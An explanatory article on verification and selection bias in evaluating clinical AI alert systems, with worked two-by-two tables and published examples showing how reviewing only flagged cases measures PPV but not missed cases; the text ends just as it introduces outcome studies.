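# Selection bias in the evaluation of clinical AI alerts

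## Clinical AI alerts and the cases they can miss

A clinical AI alert is a notice from software that a patient's encounter may contain a specified problem, such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) or an error in treatment. An encounter is one visit, admission or conversation. The software screens every encounter of a given type and flags a small share for people to look at. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) includes the example of software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a stroke or sepsis and then alerts a health professional.

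A clinical AI alert system can make two kinds of mistake. A false alert flags a patient who does not have the problem. A missed case, or false negative, is an unflagged encounter in which the problem was present. Staff learn about false alerts during normal work because someone sees each one, but a missed case looks like any other unflagged encounter. Many hospitals and clinics nonetheless judge their systems by a flagged-only review, in which people check the flagged encounters and count how many were worth flagging.

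The main kinds of alert differ in the data they use. Deterioration and sepsis scores use vital signs, laboratory results and other chart data to estimate which hospital patients are about to get worse. Imaging triage software analyses scans and moves urgent ones up the reading list. Under FDA's *Product Classification*, it provides no output from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. Medication checks compare a prescription with the rest of the chart. MedGuard, studied in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), flags a drug when nothing in the patient's chart justifies it. Language models that read visit notes can comment on the whole visit, from the patient's history to the treatment. One example is AI Consult, which is used at the Nairobi clinic network Penda Health and was studied in *AI-based Clinical Decision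 Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025).

### From record to verdict

In a hypothetical network of clinics, an AI system screens every visit for treatment errors. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, comes in with a urinary infection. The clinician prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, which can cause bleeding. The system can use only the record of the visit, which consists of the clinician's note, the diagnosis, the prescription and the patient's list of medicines. If nobody had entered warfarin in that list, the prescription would have looked ordinary.

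The system turns this record into a score from 0 to 1, say 0.91, where a higher score means an error is more likely. Real systems vary in the form of the score and how often they compute it. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside the electronic medical record, gives each hospital patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). AI Consult runs whenever a clinician finishes a key field in the record and moves on. It returns green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns, or red for a safety-critical issue that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

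A visit is flagged only if its score reaches a threshold. The invented network set its threshold at 0.80, so it flags the warfarin visit but not another visit with an equally dangerous prescription and a score of 0.78. A lower threshold catches more errors but also produces more false alerts, and clinicians who see too many false alerts begin to ignore all alerts, which they call alert fatigue. Clinicians already override most alerts from older, rule-based medication systems; *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) cites override rates of 62% to 95%. That is a reason to set thresholds high, but higher thresholds miss more cases. Penda faced the same trade-off with a language model. In early testing, AI Consult showed red for so many gaps in patients' histories that the staff settled on a more lenient standard.

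The flagged visit then joins the review queue, the list of encounters that people look at. Some queues are live. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes one at Duke University Hospital, where nurses watch a colour-coded list from a system called Sepsis Watch. When a patient meets the criteria for sepsis or is at high risk of it, a nurse reads the chart and phones the emergency physician, who agrees or disagrees that sepsis is likely. In the invented network, reviewers work through the queue after the visits are over, and they never see the visit that scored 0.78.

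In the last step, a reviewer opens the chart and decides whether the patient really had the problem. The method for deciding this is the reference standard, which may be a chart review, a laboratory test or a fixed definition that a computer can apply. Tuttle and colleagues used a fixed definition, under which a patient had sepsis if staff had ordered both a body fluid culture and antibiotics and a short severity score had risen by at least two points. If the reviewer agrees that the problem was present, the flagged encounter becomes a confirmed alert.

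The number of alerts a reviewer confirms depends on what the reviewer has to decide. Holmes, Avery and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had an expert clinician grade a language model's medication reviews of real patient records from England.

In the National Health Service, the system recognised every patient who had an issue, but it got all the issues and remedies right in only 46.9% of patients. A reviewer who asks whether anything was wrong will therefore confirm more alerts than one who asks whether the alert had the facts right. Some evaluations instead count how often clinicians accept the alerts. Physicians accepted 56.55% of MedGuard's alerts, but accepting one could mean adding a missing diagnosis to the chart without changing the drug.

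### The two-by-two table

Screened encounters fall into four groups, depending on whether they got a flag and whether they contained the problem. The letters below stand for these groups.

| | Problem present | Problem absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a: correct alerts | b: false alerts |
| Not flagged | c: missed cases | d: correctly unflagged |

This table yields four measures. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged encounters that contain the problem. Sensitivity is the share of all encounters containing the problem that the system flagged. Specificity is the share of problem-free encounters that the system left unflagged. The unflagged error rate is the share of unflagged encounters that contain the problem. Medical papers usually report one minus this rate, called the negative predictive value. Machine-learning researchers call PPV "precision" and sensitivity "recall".

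*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where all four groups are known, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 578 had an estimated chance at or above the 10% threshold. Of these, 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. Of the 316 women below the threshold, 20 had a malignant tumour and 296 a benign one.

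| Measure | Fraction | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | a / (a + b) | 414 / 578 = 72% |
| Sensitivity | a / (a + c) | 414 / 434 = 95% |
| Specificity | d / (b + d) | 296 / 460 = 64% |
| Unflagged error rate | c / (c + d) | 20 / 316 = 6% |

PPV and sensitivity are easy to confuse because both have the number of correct alerts as their numerator. PPV divides that number by all the women whom ADNEX classed as high risk, while sensitivity divides it by all the women who had cancer. The 20 women with cancer whose risk was below the threshold are therefore included in the calculation of sensitivity but not of PPV.

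PPV, the share of alerts that are correct, matters to the people who have to answer them. In *AI Monitoring*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an oversight committee asks how often a model that predicts hospital readmissions is right when it flags a patient. The model is wrong most of the time, although it passed on its standard accuracy score. If only one or two of ten flagged patients return to hospital, the care team soon learns to ignore the flags. The committee's question is a sensible check on workload, but the answer doesn't count the readmitted patients whom the model never flagged.

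Missed cases sometimes come to light. An emergency physician at Duke told Sandhu and colleagues about at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch, though this was a recollection, not a count of missed cases. Missed cases may also share a cause. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, use the term "failure mode" for an error that recurs under particular conditions, and warn that nobody may notice such errors unless they look for them. An alert system can also make a missed case worse if clinicians come to rely on it. FDA lists failing to act because nothing prompted the user among the errors that over-reliance on automation produces.

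### Why rare problems make the difference larger

Most of the problems that alerts are designed to detect are uncommon, and when a condition is rare, an alert can have high sensitivity but low PPV. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* (2020) illustrates this with a test that has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, used in two populations of 1,000 people. In the first population, 500 people have the condition. The test correctly flags 450 of them and falsely flags 100 others, for a PPV of 82%. In the second, only 50 people have the condition. The test correctly flags 45 of them and falsely flags 190 others, so PPV drops to 19%. The test's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations, but the second has many more healthy people who can be falsely flagged.

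The example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, as textbooks usually do, but both can vary between groups of patients. When Tuttle and colleagues tested the Epic model on 31,951 hospitalisations, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). PPV was nevertheless lower in the older group (13.7% against 22.9%), because the model raised far more false alerts among older patients. If sensitivity and specificity had been the same in both groups, the higher prevalence would have made PPV higher in the older group. Sensitivity was 67.1% in the older group and 35.2% in the younger, so the model missed a larger share of sepsis cases in younger patients, even though its alerts for them were more often correct.

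Rarity also makes the error rate among unflagged cases look reassuring. Across all ages in the same study, only about 1.5% of unflagged hospitalisations involved sepsis, but the unflagged group was so large that this came to about 400 hospitalisations, and the model missed 38% of all sepsis cases. Tuttle and colleagues could work this out because they applied their definition of sepsis to every hospitalisation, whereas a flagged-only review lacks data on the unflagged ones. In medication safety, *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) found that systems trained without labelled examples of errors often had a precision above 75%, but that the studies did not systematically evaluate recall.

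### The clinic network

The invented clinic network has 50,000 encounters a year. Its system flags 1,000 of them, or 2%, which is close to the 2.28% of prescriptions that MedGuard flagged. Reviewers read the charts for all 1,000 flagged encounters and none of the other 49,000. They confirm a treatment error in 800 of the flagged encounters.

| | Treatment error | No treatment error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
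| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | unknown | unknown | 49,000 |
| Total | unknown | unknown | 50,000 |

PPV is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%, which most clinicians would welcome. Sensitivity is 800 divided by the number of treatment errors in the whole network, which is unknown because nobody read the 49,000 unflagged encounters. Each percentage point in the error rate among those encounters would mean another 490 patients with an unflagged error.

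## What a review of flagged cases can and cannot measure

The reviewers in the invented network have filled in only the top row of its table, which covers flagged encounters. The number of treatment errors among the 49,000 unflagged encounters is unknown, and could be 200 (World A) or 3,200 (World B).

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, treatment error | 800 | 800 |
| Flagged, no error | 200 | 200 |
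| Not flagged, treatment error | 200 | 3,200 |
| Not flagged, no error | 48,800 | 45,800 |
| PPV | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Sensitivity | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | 800 / 4,000 = 20% |
| Unflagged error rate | 200 / 49,000 = 0.4% | 3,200 / 49,000 = 6.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 200 / 49,000 = 0.41% | 200 / 46,000 = 0.43% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of problem-free encounters that the system flagged, or one minus specificity.

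In both worlds, the reviewers read the same 1,000 charts and confirm the same 800 alerts. The system flags four out of five errors in World A but only one out of five in World B, where 3,200 visits a year end with an error that no reviewer sees. Nobody can tell from the review queue which world the network is in.

The review measures the system's yield as well as its PPV. Yield is the number of confirmed errors per 1,000 encounters screened and, like PPV, it leaves out missed errors. The network's yield is 16 per 1,000 in either world. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* used the same two measures for a system that looks for mistakes in radiology reports, with yield counted per 1,000 reports. Physicians and radiologists checked every report that the model flagged.

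Yield is easy to mistake for sensitivity. Many European cancer-screening programmes track the share of screened people in whom they find a lesion. Lei, Falcaro and colleagues (2025) warn in *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* that this figure can make sensitivity look higher than it is when nobody estimates the missed cases. A less sensitive provider can find more lesions than a better one if it screens a higher-risk population. The two worlds look alike for the same reason. Errors are four times as common in World B as in World A (8% of encounters against 2%), so a system that misses most of them still finds 16 per 1,000 encounters.

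Real systems can combine very informative flags with very low sensitivity. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* tested 42 algorithms that search health records for patients with rare diseases. For 34 of them, a flag multiplied the odds of disease by more than 100. The median negative likelihood ratio across the algorithms was 0.96. This ratio is the share of patients with the disease who got no flag, divided by the same share among patients without the disease. Most of these algorithms flag fewer than 20 patients in 100,000, so almost all patients without the disease get no flag, and a ratio of 0.96 means that about 96% of patients with the disease got none either.

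### How far each error rate can move

Based on the review alone, the network's sensitivity could be almost any value. If no unflagged encounter contained an error, the 800 confirmed errors would be the only errors, and sensitivity would be 100%. If all 49,000 unflagged encounters contained one, sensitivity would be 800 / 49,800, or 1.6%. The low extreme is absurd for a working clinic, since nearly every visit would have contained an error, but ruling it out requires general knowledge about clinics that the review doesn't provide.

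*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) credits a general version of this exercise to Kosinski and Barnhart. They consider every possible split of the unchecked patients into diseased and healthy, and plot the resulting pairs of sensitivity and specificity. They call the plotted area the test ignorance region. In the network, every flagged chart has a verdict, so the region shrinks to a curve. Along that curve, sensitivity drops steeply as the number of missed errors rises, while specificity hardly moves.

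The false-alarm rate is stable because the reviewers have counted all 200 false alerts, and only the number of problem-free encounters is uncertain. World B has 3,000 more missed errors than World A. That quadruples the number of errors, from 1,000 to 4,000, but cuts the number of problem-free encounters by only about 6%, from 49,000 to 46,000. The false-alarm rate would exceed 1% only if more than 30,000 of the 50,000 encounters contained an error. As long as errors are fairly uncommon, a flagged-only review can therefore estimate the false-alarm rate closely, but it cannot determine sensitivity. In World B, the network could truthfully advertise a specificity of 99.6% even though its system misses four out of five errors.

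### Why reading more flagged charts does not help

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved that a more thorough review of flagged cases cannot narrow the range, even with a second reader for each chart or a better statistical model. Their paper covers any filter that selects items from a large collection for people to review, such as a search that selects documents for lawyers to read in a lawsuit. The relevant items the filter leaves out correspond to the cases an alert misses.

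Their Proposition 3 concerns procedures that put an upper limit on those missed items, as a share of the whole collection. A procedure may use the filter's decision on every item and any amount of unlabelled data, but it has labels only for the selected items. Suppose the limit must be correct with at least 95% probability, whatever the true pattern of relevant items. Then, with at least 95% probability, the limit will be no lower than the share of the collection that the filter excluded. In the network, that share is 49,000 of 50,000 encounters, or 98%. The procedure can guarantee only that the missed errors do not outnumber the unflagged encounters, which we know without reviewing any charts.

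The proof is short, and it works by comparing two networks:

1. Run the procedure in World A. It receives all 50,000 records with their scores and flags, and the reviewers' verdicts on the 1,000 flagged charts. It returns an upper limit on missed errors.
2. Imagine a network with exactly the same records, scores, flags and verdicts, but with an error in every one of its 49,000 unflagged encounters.
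3. The procedure receives the same information in both networks, so it returns the same limit. If it uses random numbers, it returns each possible limit with the same probability.
4. In the imagined network, missed errors make up 98% of all encounters. The procedure has to be correct there too, so its limit must be at least 98% with 95% probability.
5. The limit in World A must therefore also be at least 98% with 95% probability, although the true figure there is 0.4%.

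Better reviewers would not change this, because the proof already assumes that every label is correct. Several more years of alerts would not change it either, because they would only add more flagged charts.

Requiring the limit to hold for every possible pattern of errors is demanding, and an analyst could drop that requirement by making an assumption about the pattern. For example, if reviewers confirm a smaller share of alerts with scores near 0.80 than of alerts with scores near 1, the analyst could extend that trend below the threshold and estimate the errors there. The estimate might be good if the score tracks the real risk. But some errors would not follow the trend, such as the dangerous antibiotic for a patient whose list of medicines omits warfarin. The flagged charts cannot show how common such errors are, so the estimate is only as good as the assumption. Anthony and Salehzadeh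 Nobari conclude that the audit has to draw labels from the excluded items, which for the network means reading a sample of unflagged charts.

Researchers outside medicine run into the same problem. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model that labels job advertisements as remote or not. A researcher who read only a sample of the advertisements labelled "remote" would have found the label almost always right, but the remote jobs that the model missed harmed the statistical analysis.

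### Verification bias

A network that has reviewed only flagged charts cannot calculate an alert's sensitivity. If it also reviews a few unflagged charts but chooses them in the wrong way, it can calculate a figure, but that figure may be biased. *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) describes this problem, known as verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects who is checked against the reference standard.

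Alonzo gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it is positive for 80 people with the disease and 90 without it. Doctors check all 170 people with positive results but only one in ten of the 830 with negative results, and they find 2 of the 20 missed cases. If only the checked patients are counted, sensitivity rises to 80 / 82, or 98%. Specificity falls from 90% to 47% because most of the healthy people with negative results are left out. PPV is 47% either way because it depends only on people with positive results, all of whom were checked.

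The distortion can be just as large in real data. Alonzo reanalyzes a study by Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test of the heart, in 487 emergency patients with chest pain. Doctors performed the reference test, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, on 62.5% of the patients with a positive ultrasound and 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among the patients who had the reference test, the ultrasound's sensitivity was 74.1%. Begg and Greenes's correction, which assumes that patients who did not have the reference test had the disease as often as those who did and had the same ultrasound result, lowered the estimate to 24.0%. That figure may be too low if doctors chose which patients with a negative ultrasound to send for the reference test partly by how ill they looked.

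Algorithms that search health records often go through the same kind of evaluation. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) notes that investigators often review every patient the algorithm flagged but only some of the others, or none. They then omit sensitivity or estimate it from a small convenience sample. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) shows that an uncorrected calculation can overstate sensitivity even when reviewers read equal numbers of flagged and unflagged charts. In its example, an algorithm classes 100 patients as having a disease and 1,000 as not having it, and reviewers read 50 charts from each group. They find 49 cases in the first group and 3 in the second, for an apparent sensitivity of 94%.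 But they read half the charts in the first group and only one-twentieth in the second. Scaled up to the full groups, the counts become 98 and 60, and sensitivity falls to 62%.

In the invented network, the unflagged charts that reviewers read come from staff. Over the year, clinicians and pharmacists report 50 unflagged visits because something looked wrong, and the reviewers find a treatment error in 40 of them. The network now knows of 840 errors, 800 of which its system flagged. If it reported 800/840, or 95%, as the system's sensitivity, it would overstate the true figure in both World A and World B, because staff noticed only some of the missed errors. The true sensitivity is 80% in World A, where they noticed 40 of 200 missed errors, and 20% in World B, where they noticed 40 of 3,200.

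The Begg and Greenes correction does not work here, because the staff reported these visits after seeing a problem. Of the 50 reported charts, 40 (80%) contained errors. Applying that rate to all 49,000 unflagged encounters gives 39,200 missed errors and a sensitivity of 2%, which is far too low in either world. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) describes methods for cases in which the chance of being checked depends on the disease itself. One of them requires the analyst to know how much more likely a patient with the disease was to be checked than a patient without it. The 50 charts cannot supply that ratio, because they are consistent with both World B, where the staff were about 57 times as likely to report a visit with an error as one without, and World A, where they were about 976 times as likely.

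The staff reports do set an upper limit on sensitivity. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) makes this point about online platforms that remove posts for breaking their rules. Each confirmed report of a post that the platform should have removed raises the minimum number of misses, which lowers the highest sensitivity the platform could have. The limit is valid only if the platform has counted all its correct removals, which is hard when several teams and programs remove posts separately. The network has counted all its correct alerts, because its reviewers read every flagged chart. Its sensitivity is therefore at most 95%, which is true in both worlds but narrows the range only a little.

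### Using an outside estimate of prevalence

If the network learns from some other source how common treatment errors are, it can work out sensitivity without reading another chart. Dividing the top and bottom of the sensitivity fraction by the total number of encounters turns the number of correctly flagged errors into PPV times the flag rate (the share of encounters that the system flags), and the number of all errors into prevalence:

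sensitivity = PPV × flag rate / prevalence

Bhasin and colleagues also multiply PPV by flag rate to find the share of all patients whom an algorithm correctly classes as having a disease. For the network, this is 0.80 × 0.02, or 1.6% of encounters. Dividing by prevalence gives a sensitivity of 80% in World A, where prevalence is 2%, and 20% in World B, where it is 8%.

Any uncertainty about prevalence makes sensitivity uncertain too. If the best outside estimate is that 3% to 5% of visits contain an error, sensitivity is between 32% and 53%. Even an upper limit on prevalence can be useful. If evidence shows that no more than 4% of visits contain an error, sensitivity is at least 40%. The formula also provides a crude check on the outside source. An estimate below 1.6% cannot be right for this network, because reviewers have already confirmed errors in 1.6% of its visits, so the source must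 measure something else or cover different patients.

Such mismatches are the main weakness of the method. The outside estimate has to use the same definition of an error as the reviewers did and apply to the same kind of patients. A study that counted only errors that harmed someone would give a lower prevalence, and the formula would then overestimate sensitivity. The estimate also cannot come from records that the alerts have influenced, because clinicians look harder for errors in the visits that the system flagged.

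Such an estimate can become less reliable over time, as cancer screening shows. One measure in the review by Lei and colleagues divides the number of cancers that appear between screening rounds by the number expected without screening, which is based on cancer rates from before the programme began. As risk factors change, the old rates become a poorer guide, and the measure usually stops being informative once a programme is established. A hospital that relied on an error rate from before it introduced electronic prescribing would have a similar problem.

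### Comparing two systems

Many decisions about alert systems are choices between two products, or between an old version and a new one, and a review of flagged cases can partly inform these choices. Suppose the network runs a second system on the same 50,000 encounters, and reviewers read every chart that either system flags. The second system flags 1,200 encounters, and the reviewers confirm an error in 600 of them.

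The total number of errors is unknown, but it is the same for both systems because they screened the same encounters, so it cancels out of the ratio of their sensitivities. The original system is 800 / 600, or 1.33, times as sensitive as its rival. Their sensitivities would be 80% and 60% in World A, and 20% and 15% in World B. Similarly, the original system's false-alarm rate is 200 / 600, or one third, of its rival's. The network therefore has good reason to keep the original system, but it still does not know whether either system is good enough. The same calculation can compare a system with itself at a lower threshold, if reviewers also read the charts that the lower threshold adds.

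Schatzkin and colleagues proposed this way of comparing tests in 1987, and cancer researchers adopted it because they could not ethically or practically perform biopsies on everyone with a negative result. Coibion (1994), in *Is there a role for cervicography in the detection of premalignant lesions*, used it to compare tests for early signs of cervical cancer. Women with negative results had no biopsy, so the study reported the ratio of one test's detection rate to the other's. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a hypothetical example in which 82 patients have CT and MRI scans for lung cancer. The 61 patients with at least one positive scan have a biopsy. The other 21 do not, so nobody can calculate the sensitivity of either scan.

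The ratio is reliable only if the unknown number of cases cancels. It may not cancel when each system runs in different clinics, since one group of clinics may see more errors than the other. Even random assignment may not make the numbers equal. In *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021) discuss a cervical screening trial that randomly assigned women either to collect their own samples or to have a health professional do it. More women dropped out of the second group, and those who dropped out may have been at higher risk, which would leave fewer cases for that group's test to find. Alonzo, Braun and Moskowitz also warn, in *Small sample estimation of relative accuracy for binary screening tests*, that estimates of relative accuracy perform poorly in small samples.

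Some researchers turn the comparison into absolute figures. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* describes a study that gave women three different tests. The researchers reasoned that a woman with three negative results almost certainly had no disease, so they treated the cases found by at least one test as practically all the cases. That reasoning is more plausible when the tests, such as a virus test and a microscope examination of cells, look for different signs of disease. Two alert systems that read the same medical record are more likely to miss the same errors, because neither has the information the record leaves out.

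## How confirmed alerts come to count as proof of success

When a reviewer in the invented network confirms the alert on the warfarin visit, they judge only that this patient's prescription was dangerous and the alert was correct. Within a year, that verdict can become part of a claim about the whole system. The review software logs it with 999 others, and a quality team puts "80% of alerts confirmed" on a dashboard. Managers ask for a higher rate, and engineers adjust the system until they get one. The network then publishes the new rate, perhaps as "accuracy", without mentioning the 49,000 encounters that nobody read.

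The confirmation rate describes the alerts, but people come to read it as a description of the system because they have no other number. This can happen without anyone saying anything false. Other numbers are missing partly because of cost. Staff produce the confirmation rate through work they do anyway, while estimating missed cases requires extra chart reviews. IHI acknowledges that most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring, and that most rely on manual audits and periodic reviews.

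### The tuning trap

Suppose the engineers raise the threshold above 0.80 until the system flags only 500 of the year's visits, and that the reviewers had confirmed 475 of those 500. In World A, where the original system missed 200 errors, the change has these effects:

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 |
| Confirmed errors | 800 | 475 |
| False alerts | 200 | 25 |
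| PPV | 80% | 95% |
| Missed errors | 200 | 525 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 47.5% |

PPV rises by 15 percentage points, and false alerts almost disappear. But the 500 visits dropped from the queue contained 325 errors, so almost two-thirds of the discarded alerts were correct, and the system now misses more errors than it catches.

When the network raises the threshold, it can measure this loss because reviewers have already judged all 1,000 of the old alerts. The new threshold keeps 475 of the 800 confirmed errors, or 59%, so sensitivity falls by about two-fifths however many errors the old system missed. In World B, it falls from 20% to 12%. A year later, the network can't measure the loss among its new visits, because those that score between the old and new thresholds produce no alert and no reviewer reads them.

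Raising a threshold can still be the right choice, because it reduces alert fatigue and would leave the network's reviewers 500 fewer charts to read. But it is a mistake to judge the change by PPV alone, because PPV goes up whenever the discarded alerts were less accurate than the average alert, even if most of them were correct.

Besides adjusting the threshold, engineers can disable a rule, rewrite a language model's instructions, or train a second model to withhold unwanted alerts. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* describes a second model of this kind for a teaching hospital in Taiwan. Its developers used only the 9,213 prescriptions that had triggered an alert over ten months, about 3% of all prescriptions. Such data can show which alerts to withhold, but they contain no examples of errors that the original system missed.

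Some developers use clinicians' reactions to alerts as the target for their models. Baron, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance*, built models that predict whether a clinician will accept an alert's advice, so that a hospital could send fewer alerts that clinicians would reject. But clinicians also reject good alerts. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, studied a sepsis alert at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Among patients who met a sepsis definition that the researchers applied afterwards, clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated and dismissed the rest. Dismissals were more common when the patient was younger or lacked key symptoms of sepsis. If engineers tuned such a system for acceptance, it would flag fewer of the patients whose sepsis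 is hardest to recognise, who are also the patients an alert could help most.

### What published confirmation rates count

The company Waymark manages care for patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes). Its AI Oracle reads community health workers' notes, along with pharmacy and hospital data, and sends alerts about urgent threats such as a housing crisis or a patient who has stopped taking medicine. Ratcliffe, Morgan and colleagues described the system in NEJM Catalyst in February 2026. According to AcademicJobs' *Waymark's AI Oracle Ushers in Proactive Population Health Era*, the company first ran it silently to measure its baseline performance, and clinical leaders then rewrote the model's instructions. Within 12 weeks, the confirmation rate, meaning the share of safety alerts that were correct and called for action, rose from 68% of 147 alerts to more than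 95% of 203.

Both figures are PPVs, corresponding to about 100 good alerts in the first batch and at least 193 in the second. The care teams clearly benefited, because they had far fewer useless messages to deal with. But the PPVs do not show whether the new instructions removed only false alerts or also removed some alerts about real threats. The rise in the number of good alerts does not show this either, since it depends on how many notes each batch came from and how many threats those notes contained. Waymark could check by running the old and new instructions on the same notes and reviewing the alerts that only the old ones produced.

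AcademicJobs nonetheless presents the change as an improvement in accuracy. It also cites a 22.9% reduction in emergency and hospital visits among Waymark's patients, but that result came before the AI Oracle.

A much larger example comes from a hospital in Beijing and its three branches, where software compares each patient's record with rules based on national diagnostic criteria and reminds doctors to report infectious diseases to the authorities. *Construction and effectiveness evaluation of a knowledge-based infectious disease monitoring* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports that the software analysed 4,497,091 records in a year and issued 12,027 alerts, about one for every 374 records. Doctors reported a case after 6,570 of the alerts (54.63%), judged another 5,269 (43.80%) valid but did not report them, and called 188 (1.56%) invalid. Adding the first two groups together, the researchers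 conclude that 98.43% of the alerts were clinically effective.

That rate depends on a generous definition of a valid alert. Many of the valid but unreported alerts concerned patients who already had a diagnosis from another hospital or were returning for a follow-up visit. Counting only alerts that led to a report as successes gives a rate of 55%. The average also combines rules with very different results. Doctors reported none of the alerts from rules for suspected cases and 2.75% of those from rules based on symptoms and history. Of the alerts they reported, 87% came from positive COVID-19 tests, which software can find easily.

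Wang and colleagues report that the missed-case rate fell from 5.74% in the year before the system to 1.22% in the year after. This rate divides the cases that doctors should have reported but did not by the number of infectious disease cases in the same period. In the second year it was 80 / 6,570, and 6,570 is exactly the number of alerts that led to a report. The rate does not measure the alert's false negatives, because a patient whose infection triggered no rule and whose doctor never recognised it would appear in neither number. The denominator also more than doubled, from 3,117 to 6,570, in a year when most reports concerned COVID-19. The count of missed reports fell by 55%, from 179 to 80, which is a real improvement but smaller than the 79% fall in the rate.

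Experts at the hospital also revise any rule whose alerts doctors mark invalid more than half the time over three months. The team disabled a rule that flagged anyone with diarrhoea for suspected bacterial dysentery, because too many other illnesses cause diarrhoea. The replacement requires a stool examination with particular findings. This is a sensible way to cut false alerts, but the rule no longer flags a patient with dysentery whose doctor never orders the examination. Since a missed patient produces no alert for a doctor to mark, the three-month check would not reveal the problem.

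### Audits of medication alerts

Audits of medication alerts often follow the same design, with a more careful review of each chart. MedAware, a commercial system, looks for prescriptions that are unusual compared with past prescribing. In *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017) ran this kind of screening on five years of records from 747,985 patients. It produced 15,693 alerts, and the researchers reviewed 300 of the flagged charts. About 75% of the reviewed alerts identified possible medication errors, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the paper. The researchers judged three-quarters of those valid alerts clinically useful, or roughly 56% of all reviewed alerts.

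Rozenblum and colleagues did a similar study of outpatient records from two academic medical centres in Boston. MedAware generated 10,668 alerts, and according to Physician's Weekly, reviewers checked a random sample of 300. Of these, they found that 92% were accurate according to the structured data in the record and 79.7% were clinically valid. A random sample of that size gives the second figure a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the study provides a good estimate of PPV but not of sensitivity.

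The Boston researchers also compared MedAware with the hospitals' existing alert system, which would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. This is evidence that MedAware found problems the older system missed. The opposite comparison matters just as much to a hospital considering replacing its old system, because errors that only the older system caught would be the first known errors that MedAware missed.

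At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, Segal and colleagues tested MedAware on live prescriptions. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* reports 78,017 screened prescriptions, 282 alerts and 135 prescriptions that doctors stopped or changed. Because the number of screened prescriptions is known, readers can calculate the yield (1.7 stopped or changed prescriptions per 1,000). The staff assessed the alerts, but the number of errors among the other 77,735 prescriptions is unknown.

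*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a policy article that recommends approaches for health care leaders to adopt, cites these studies as evidence of success. It describes MedAware as validated on more than 7 million lives and reports high accuracy and few false positives at Sheba. The two Boston audits checked 300 charts each, all from patients with alerts, but a reader could easily take the larger figure to mean that someone had checked 7 million patients for errors.

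Bonesteel and colleagues also compare MedAware with Sheba's older rule-based system. MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts, which were 5 times more clinically relevant and caused over 8 times as many prescribing changes. If the last two figures are rates per alert, MedAware led to only about one-twelfth as many changes in total, because it produced a hundredth as many alerts and each was eight times as likely to change a prescription. Some of the older system's changes may have been unimportant, and Sheba kept that system running alongside MedAware. But a hospital that switched off its old alerts because of this comparison could lose far more corrections than it gained.

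Researchers can measure recall (sensitivity) for such systems when they have a verdict on every prescription, and the results vary widely. The review by Hêche and colleagues includes a French model that predicts when a pharmacist will intervene in a prescription. It identified 46% of the interventions in its test data. A Japanese model for corrections to doses of prednisolone, a steroid, identified 95%, but only 1.3% of its flags were correct. Reviewing only the flagged prescriptions would have revealed the Japanese model's false alarms but not the French model's misses. Even these recall figures depend on how complete the labels are. Several of the models in the review were trained on errors that routine checks had caught, and routine checks miss some errors.

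### When flagged patients do better

A fall in deaths is more impressive than a high confirmation rate, because it concerns what happens to patients. But many outcome studies include only patients the system flagged, so they can show whether those patients benefited but not how many others the system missed.

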